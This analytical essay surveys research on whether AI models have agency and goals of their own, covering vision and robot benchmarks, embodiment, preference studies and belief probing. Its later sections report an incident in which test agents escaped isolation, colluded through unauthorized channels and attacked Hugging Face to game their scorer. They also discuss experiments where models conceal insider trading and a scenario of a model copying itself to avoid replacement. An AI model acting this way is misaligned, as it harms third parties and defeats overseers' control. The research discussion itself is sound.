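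All these models date from 2025, and agents have since become much better at checking their work in games and software. Running Butter-Bench again would show whether they also check their work when controlling a robot in an office. For now, something other than the LLM may be limiting household robots. Sharrock and colleagues note that the robot company Figure used a fairly small language model, and they think the network that controls the robot's hands is what limits tasks such as folding clothes.

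### Seeing without moving

Vision can be tested without a robot. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 picture questions that require almost no knowledge or language to answer. One involves following tangled lines from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to find which of three colored bins each object goes into. Others involve counting the blocks in a pile, including hidden ones, or finding the piece that fits a hole.

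Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2. The adults made no mistakes when counting blocks, but no model scored above 20.5 percent on that task.

Children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 also took a short version, with 20 children in each age group. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, which read the values off the published chart, three-year-olds scored about 40 percent, six-year-olds about 65 and twelve-year-olds about 88. Gemini scored about 45 percent, and the other models scored below the three-year-olds. The short version has only 20 questions, so Gemini beat the three-year-olds by the equivalent of one question and trailed the six-year-olds by four. The children also all came from one school. These limits make rankings of individual models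 against particular ages unreliable, but they don't undermine the gap between every model and the adults on the full test.

Liang Chen and his colleagues think the models fail because they turn pictures into words. Where a person would follow a line with their eyes, a model describes it ("curves down, runs along the bottom") and switches to the wrong line at a crossing, because the description fits both. If this is right, a system that answers by drawing should do better. The researchers tested this with image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best one succeeded on 18.3 percent of questions, and none solved any of the mazes. These scores aren't directly comparable with the others, because the questions and the scoring differed, but they suggest that turning pictures into words is at most part of the problem.

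Scores have risen since January, according to the developers' own measurements. In *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot AI reports that the model scored 39.8 percent, or 68.5 percent when it could run programs. Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, published the following figures in August 2026.

| Model | Unaided | With programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | Not reported |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | Not reported |
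| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |

Qwen3.8-27B scored more than twice as high as Qwen3.6-27B with the same number of parameters, so better training must account for most of the gain. Liang Chen's group had made 1,400 practice questions of the same kinds, and a developer could easily make many more, so the scores may reflect skill at these puzzles more than sight in general. Writing programs probably helps because a model can use them to enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel. This is a sensible way to solve a maze, but a three-year-old can solve one without a program.

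METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, yet the model got seven out of eight BabyVision questions wrong. Perception and the pursuit of goals developed together in animals, but Opus 4.6 had considerable ability to pursue goals and very little ability to perceive. Poor sight in a machine is therefore weak evidence that it lacks agency.

### Two hard tasks that gave way

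Object recognition was once a standard example of a task that only living things could do. MIT set students to work on computer vision in the summer of 1966, but in 2012 programs still made many mistakes with photographs. In that year's ImageNet contest, each program could name five candidates for the object in a picture. The best conventional program missed the right answer 26 percent of the time, while a neural network missed it 15 percent of the time. By 2015 the best network's error rate was under 4 percent, compared with about 5 percent for Andrej Karpathy, who had trained himself on the same task.

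Once the method, the chips and the labeled photographs were all available, AI took three years to reach human level on this test. Reliability outside the test took longer, as the skin-cancer network that learned to recognize rulers shows, and BabyVision's puzzles show how much of vision the test didn't cover.

Self-driving cars took much longer. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix eleven years later, in 2020. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that Waymo's cars have been on public roads for more than 15 years. Stanford HAI now calls autonomous vehicles a notable exception among robots because they have been deployed at mass scale.

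How safe they are is less certain. Narayanan writes that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers, while Stanford HAI speaks more cautiously of promising early safety records. One reason for caution is arithmetic. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as that, its chance of driving m million miles without a death would be

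e^(−m / 80)

which falls below 5 percent only at 240 million miles. A company can measure minor crashes much sooner, but it takes an enormous amount of driving to establish that a car rarely kills anyone.

A mislabeled photograph harms almost nobody, so companies could use object recognition while it was still improving, but a self-driving car that is right only 99 percent of the time is too dangerous to use. In other respects, driving was easier than household work, because a car has only a few controls, is supposed to avoid touching things, and can record data while a person drives it. A household robot has to touch nearly everything, but it can drop a sock and try again. It might therefore become useful at a lower standard of reliability than a car, except for tasks where a mistake could injure someone, such as carrying boiling water or lifting a child.

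Narayanan warns against "false comfort" about robots. Anyone extrapolating from computer vision in 2010 would have missed the breakthrough of 2012, and the Robot Olympics surprised its designer. But the history of self-driving cars shows that years can pass between an impressive video and a product that people trust, so a breakthrough in training wouldn't make kitchen robots common the following year.

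### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some researchers think a mind can't be intelligent, or can't become intelligent, without a body. Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors' example of Stephen Hawking only partly answers them. Hawking developed the disease that paralyzed him at 21, after a childhood of walking, climbing and handling things, so his case shows that a mind can survive the loss of movement, but not that it can develop without it.

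Bodily skill and agency can exist separately. Stephen Hawking kept his agency when he lost his bodily skill. A welding robot in a car factory can place its torch within a fraction of a millimeter, thousands of times a day, but it has very little agency. If a car body fails to arrive, the robot may run its welding routine anyway unless an engineer has added a sensor to detect this. So although clumsy robots support Moravec's paradox, they aren't evidence for or against an LLM's ability to pursue a goal.

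Yann LeCun's case for the physical world is about the amount of data. In lectures since 2024 he has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A small child has already received about as much data as there is in all the text used to train a leading LLM, and nearly all of the child's data is about how the physical world looks and moves. LeCun concludes that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence.

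But the calculation counts bytes, and most of what reaches the eye is nearly identical to what reached it a moment before. Children blind from birth receive none of this data and still grow up as intelligent as others, which is hard to explain if the quantity is what matters. They do have touch, hearing and the results of their own actions, so their development is not evidence that text alone is enough. The argument also applies only to training on text alone, which leading developers no longer do. LeCun himself wants to train networks on video, which would give them the visual data without a body.

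Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, defend a position between the two camps. (This is Shrikanth Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California.) Grounding is whatever ties symbols to things outside them, so that "hot" is connected to what happens when something is hot. A body provides grounding, but they argue that a digital environment with consistent rules can provide it too. They define intelligence as having four properties and take them in turn:

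- Motivation requires a ranking of states as better or worse, and the ranking has to come from something outside the symbols.
- Prediction doesn't even require grounding, since LLMs learned to predict language from text.
- Understanding causes requires acting and seeing what changes, in any environment with stable rules.
- Learning from experience requires feedback, which programs already get in chess and Go.

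None of the four requires a body, so intelligence doesn't either. Their example is an agent that runs on a server and has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It sells small programs and code fixes, keeps notes on which work pays best, and asks a cooperative human to transfer money and get past websites that block bots.

Critics can object that the agent uses a human body whenever it asks the human for help, but the human only follows instructions, as a paralyzed person's assistant might. Critics can also object that a digital world is too thin compared with the physical one. Ma and Narayanan call this a practical limit, and concede that AI will probably arise first from embodiment because a rich, consistent simulation is so hard to build. That concession looks too generous to embodiment after 2026, when the most capable agents learned in software and robots lagged behind. Enactivists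 will reject the definition because it includes nothing about staying alive.

Ma and Narayanan's definition doesn't require an intelligent system to choose its own goals, and they say that an uncaring program that only follows instructions could qualify. But three of their four properties involve pursuing something, acting on an environment or learning from the results. On their account, a bare network that only predicts text has just one of the four, and it acquires the others when somebody gives it a goal, tools and feedback. They therefore agree with Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors, who use the example of Hawking in his wheelchair, that a mind doesn't need a body, but disagree with them about whether intelligence requires agency.

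## Whether models pursue goals of their own

The games, freelance projects and robot trials couldn't show whether a model has goals of its own, because a person chose the goal every time. A system can be good at pursuing assigned goals without having any of its own, as a guided missile is. The reverse is also possible, since cats have many goals of their own but pursue very few that their owners assign.

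### Ability and effort

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates these causes by having models stack simulated blocks and also testing each skill the task requires separately.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. It can measure the blocks any number of times, with a typical error of 10 percent per measurement. Averaging n measurements divides this error by √n, so for an 8-centimeter block, the typical error falls from 0.8 centimeters after one measurement to 0.2 after 16.

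The researchers also give the model a sub-task in which measuring a block is the whole job. They take the errors it makes there and simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully in the main task. Its goal-directedness is then

(actual score − random score) / (predicted score with full use of its ability − random score)

In an invented example, the blocks are 6, 7, 8 and 9 centimeters high, so the best two-block tower is 17 centimeters and a random pair averages 15. Model A measures well when that is its only task, and the simulation predicts that its towers will average 16.8 centimeters. They actually average 16.2, so its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67. Model B is worse at measuring, so the simulation predicts an average of only 16.2. Its towers do average 16.2, so it scores 1 for building as well as its measuring ability allows.

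Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, on this task and three others that involved planning or building. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. Models in the bandit experiments also failed to act on what they knew.

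The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on all four tasks, which suggests that it is a fairly general trait. This order differed from their ranking by ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a configuration it was given, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the configuration. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance but didn't close the gap, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse.

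The measure works only for tasks that divide neatly into sub-tasks, and it assumes that the model knows how to combine them. The researchers also left out runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps. This probably inflates the weaker models' scores, since never finishing is one way of failing to pursue a goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored so close to 1 that the researchers couldn't be sure they fell short of it, so the block tasks were already nearly too easy to distinguish the best models of early 2025.

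A low score can also result from a competing objective, which matters for whether models have endogenous goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that background objective at the expense of the one in the prompt, much as an animal trades off food against energy.

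Keeping to a goal is a further skill. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to pressure towards competing ones. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. All the models drifted to some extent. The drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the text as it got longer, so it looks more like distraction than the pursuit of a rival goal.

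A system's success at assigned goals is weak evidence about its own goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with a different internal objective might still comply because compliance also serves that objective.

### Stable preferences

One way to look for a system's own goals is to ask what it prefers without giving it a task. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models this way, using 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each question gave a model two descriptions and asked which state it would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. The study asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

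They then looked for a set of numbers, or utilities, that would explain the choices. In their model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time.

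The choices of larger models fitted this formula better. They also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in 25 percent of triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 percent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's calculated utilities implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

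Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in LLMs "in a meaningful sense". The results show that the answers aren't random, but consistency is a low standard for having goals. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option would never produce a cycle of preferences, and it doesn't want anything. The open-ended questions are better evidence because the utilities predicted answers in a different format, but those answers were still only text.

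The usual objection is that LLMs' answers change with the wording. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that small changes to a prompt can produce large changes in output, and that this undermines the stability we expect of an agent's goals. *Utility Engineering* partly avoids the problem by presenting each pair of options in both orders. However, a model that always answered "A" would then appear indifferent between all the options, so combining the orders can hide instability as well as correct for it.

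*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* shows how large the effect of wording can be. In one experiment, a model plays a trading program that has used an inside tip, and a manager asks about it. The experiment measures how strongly the model prefers an answer that conceals the tip. When the question was phrased positively, Google's Gemma 4 was 59 percentage points more likely to conceal the tip if the manager didn't already know about it. When the question was phrased negatively, the difference was 8 points. For Qwen 3.6, the differences were 25 points and 1 point. The direction was the same in every case, but the size of the difference depended mostly on the phrasing.

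Wording affects people's choices too, and people still have preferences, so the objection doesn't show that LLMs have none. But it is a reason to put little trust in precise figures, such as how many lives of one nationality a model would trade for one life of another.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, raise a more serious problem for anyone interested in agency, which is that a model's stated preferences may not predict what it would do as an agent. They compare asking a bare model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid replacement with what an agent would encounter in an office. The agent would see a stream of chat about lunch, a fire-safety policy and an email that mentioned the new model. It would have to notice that the email mattered, think of copying itself and then do so. They acknowledge that their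 evidence is preliminary and that how well answers predict an agent's behavior is still an open question.

### Beliefs that guide answers

Researchers can also look inside the network instead of relying on what it writes. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, whose parameters are public, against a condition from theories of consciousness. The condition requires a system to form beliefs, act on them, and revise them by monitoring its own thinking.

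Suppose the prompt states that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital. As the model reasons, its internal states may represent both Paris and New York. To find out which is stronger, the researchers copied the internal state at each point into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to write about Paris, they counted Paris as present in that state. The "dominance" of a belief is the share of states in which they found it.

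The measure was the dominance of the correct answer minus that of the false one. For Gemma, the median difference was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false claim and −0.35 when it asserted one without giving a source. The difference was −0.40 when the prompt attributed the claim to an encyclopedia and −0.22 when it attributed it to an anonymous Reddit post. Llama relied more on its prior knowledge, and its difference fell from 0.61 to 0.21 when the claim had no source.

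While the model was still reasoning, the researchers then strengthened its internal representation of the answer it had not chosen, stopping just before it answered. This moved the model's scores for the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model, the task and which answer they strengthened. Chance would be 50 percent. Any shift in the intended direction counted as a success, even if the model's answer stayed the same.

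To test self-monitoring, the researchers showed the model 30 questions, each labeled low, medium or high for how dominant a certain belief had been, without explaining the labels. The model then labeled new questions with 34 to 54 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, Llama did no better than chance. The researchers also injected the false belief into Gemma without changing the text of the factual questions. The share of questions for which Gemma labeled that belief "high" rose from 17 to 47 percent, so its reports depended at least partly on its internal state.

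This is good evidence that internal representations help cause an LLM's answers, and modest evidence that a model can detect them. It is weaker evidence that the model uses what it detects to revise its beliefs, and the researchers call their evidence for monitoring preliminary. "Agency" in the title also has a weaker sense than readers might expect. An agent needs both beliefs and goals, and the experiment concerns beliefs. The model's only action was giving a final answer, and the goal of answering came from the prompt.

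### An attack nobody had asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when many of the agents went far beyond their tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, which nobody had asked them to do. Some 700 also took part, unprompted, in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

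Early reports described the attack as an overzealous attempt to pass a test. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models had been looking for the answers and that OpenAI had found no malicious intent. Wijk and colleagues, who saw more than a thousand transcripts, report that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and that these agents looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

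The incident is stronger evidence about whether models pursue goals than any benchmark. The agents kept going for days, divided up the work and changed their approach when something failed. One of them assigned jobs to hundreds of others. Everitt and colleagues had warned in 2025 that too much goal-directedness could lead a system to use unethical means, and the agents' written reasoning fits that warning. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway.

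It is harder to decide whether the agents had goals of their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. An agent that searches for the solution to its task is still doing the task, though dishonestly, while one that studies the scorer is trying to be marked as having done it. Nobody had explicitly assigned that second goal, but one would expect it from training that rewards passing marks. Greenblatt's (2026) summary under the same title notes OpenAI's disclosure that agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May, so they may already have had practice at acting without authorization.

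The strangest behavior was that some agents ran experiments that risked or ruined their own tasks to get information for what they called the "collective". An agent that does this is not pursuing its assigned goal, and the investigators report that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". But the agents that sacrificed their tasks often gave up little. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. The recruits were also reading persuasive requests, which work on an LLM much as a prompt does. Most of the 700 agents got the idea of attacking Hugging Face from other agents' messages. The agents that started the cooperation are more likely to have had a goal that nobody gave them.

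The evidence has other limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, although they say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Other models might not behave this way, because most of the activity came from one unreleased model that the report calls highly persistent. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

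Sekatskaya also claims that current reasoning models show a functional form of self-preservation. In the incident, however, several agents deliberately ended their own runs to help the rest, which an agent with a strong drive to preserve its run would not do. One could reply that ending a run doesn't destroy the model, since its parameters survive, but then it is unclear what a model would be preserving. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-preservation, like that for agency, as only "weakly plausible". Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models more strongly disliked outcomes in which their preferences changed, but they say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

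### When outside causes explain everything

Yakov Pyotr Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that no existing experiment on deception establishes that a model acts on an objective of its own. His argument has four steps:

1. A model's training and its input determine its response, apart from randomness in picking tokens, and randomness doesn't supply an objective.
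2. The prompt can contain an objective, training data can teach one, and the harness can keep the model working on one.
3. If these explain a behavior, there is no need to suppose that the model has an objective of its own.
4. So the behavior doesn't prove that it has one.

He applies this to the Hugging Face incident. The prompt supplied the objective, and the software repeatedly called the model and returned the results until a stopping condition was met. He considers the incident strong evidence of capability and of a risk to control, but not of malicious agency.

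His experiments show why the source of a behavior matters. In the trading scenario, he compared a prompt that gave the model a motive for concealing the tip with one that also told it to conceal the tip. Adding that instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. An experimenter who included the instruction and then reported that the model was scheming would be attributing to the model a tactic that came from the prompt. Both models are fairly small, and the experiment doesn't show that larger ones can't work out such tactics themselves.

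Another of his experiments gives a reason to distrust what models report about themselves. He told a model to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten, because the model had made no choice until he asked. When a model explains its goal after acting, it may likewise be making up the explanation. Reasoning written before an action is better evidence, because it becomes part of the input to later steps. In the same experiment, once a choice was in the text, the model's later answers matched it about 99 percent of the time. Much of the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read was written before the action.

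The third step of the argument is the one to test, and one way is to apply it to animals. Evolution built the male fruit fly's nervous system, and the sight and smell of a female trigger its courtship. Together these explain the behavior without any objective that the fly added itself. If a creature has no goals of its own whenever outside causes fully explain its behavior, then flies have none, and neither do people, whose aims come from genes, upbringing and circumstances.

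Shkolnikov can't accept that conclusion, since he grants agency even to bacteria. His reason is that the environment doesn't fully specify their internal state, but the prompt doesn't specify an LLM's parameters either. He can deny that LLMs have agency only by counting training, but not evolution, as an outside source of internal state.

He also suggests that machines may need to learn from the physical world to have agency, because no training program fully determines what happens there. But a fruit fly that hatches in a laboratory bottle, where people control its food, light and company, is still interested in mates.

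The argument therefore holds for goals supplied by prompts and harnesses, but not for goals learned in training. A goal that disappears with the prompt belongs to the prompt. But if training stored a goal in the model, and that goal persisted under different instructions, it would be as much the model's own as courtship is the fly's. Enactivists will disagree, but for different reasons than Shkolnikov's.

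One weakness of the comparison with animals is that no instruction will turn a fruit fly against mating, while the same LLM can play a fraudulent trader in one conversation and a compliance officer in the next. Training may have given the model many characters, each with its own goals, instead of one set of goals. Shkolnikov makes a related point, that a role's objective doesn't become the model's just because the model plays that role. Researchers can find out whether anything stays constant across the characters.

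### How to tell the cases apart

Psychologists face a similar problem with a rat that presses a lever that delivers food. The rat may want the food, or it may press out of habit. To find out which, they make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and see whether it keeps pressing. If it stops, it was pressing to get the food.

Researchers could test an agent that seems to want passing marks in the same way, by changing one thing at a time and comparing the results with what each explanation predicts.

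| Source of the behavior | The prompt assigns something unrelated | The harness no longer makes the agent retry | The usual route to a pass is blocked | Passing marks no longer exist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt | Stops | Continues | Tries another route | Stops |
| The harness | Continues | Stops | Tries another route | Stops |
| A habit from training | Continues | Continues | Repeats the old attempt | Continues |
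| A goal stored by training | Continues | Continues | Tries another route | Stops |

Only the explanation that the model has a stored goal predicts the last row. Persistence alone would not be enough to show a goal because, as Shkolnikov points out, a model without any objective also keeps producing text until it outputs an end token. Real behavior will probably have several causes, so researchers would have to compare how much each change reduces it. They should also repeat the tests with the model in many roles, because a goal that appeared only when the model played an ambitious student would belong to the character.

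Looking inside the network could strengthen the case. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilizes one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioral tests of an LLM agent that has to reach a target square on a grid with a study of its internal representations. Researchers could also look for a representation of passing marks and weaken it, as Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues altered beliefs. If the agent has a stored goal, it should then lose interest in marks across very different tasks while remaining just as able to do them.

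A model might recognize that it is in one of these tests and behave differently. Uuk and colleagues add that realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviors may be impossible to run responsibly, and a clear result would not be worth a second Hugging Face incident. Researchers can test harmless goals instead, such as a preference for one color of block, but dangerous goals may not work the same way.

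To find out where a stored goal came from, researchers would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether automatic scorers rewarded them, then give both the full set of tests. If only the rewarded copy pursued marks regardless of its instructions, training on marks would have created the goal. University researchers could afford to do this with small models, but only the developers have the training data and computing power to do it with models like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.
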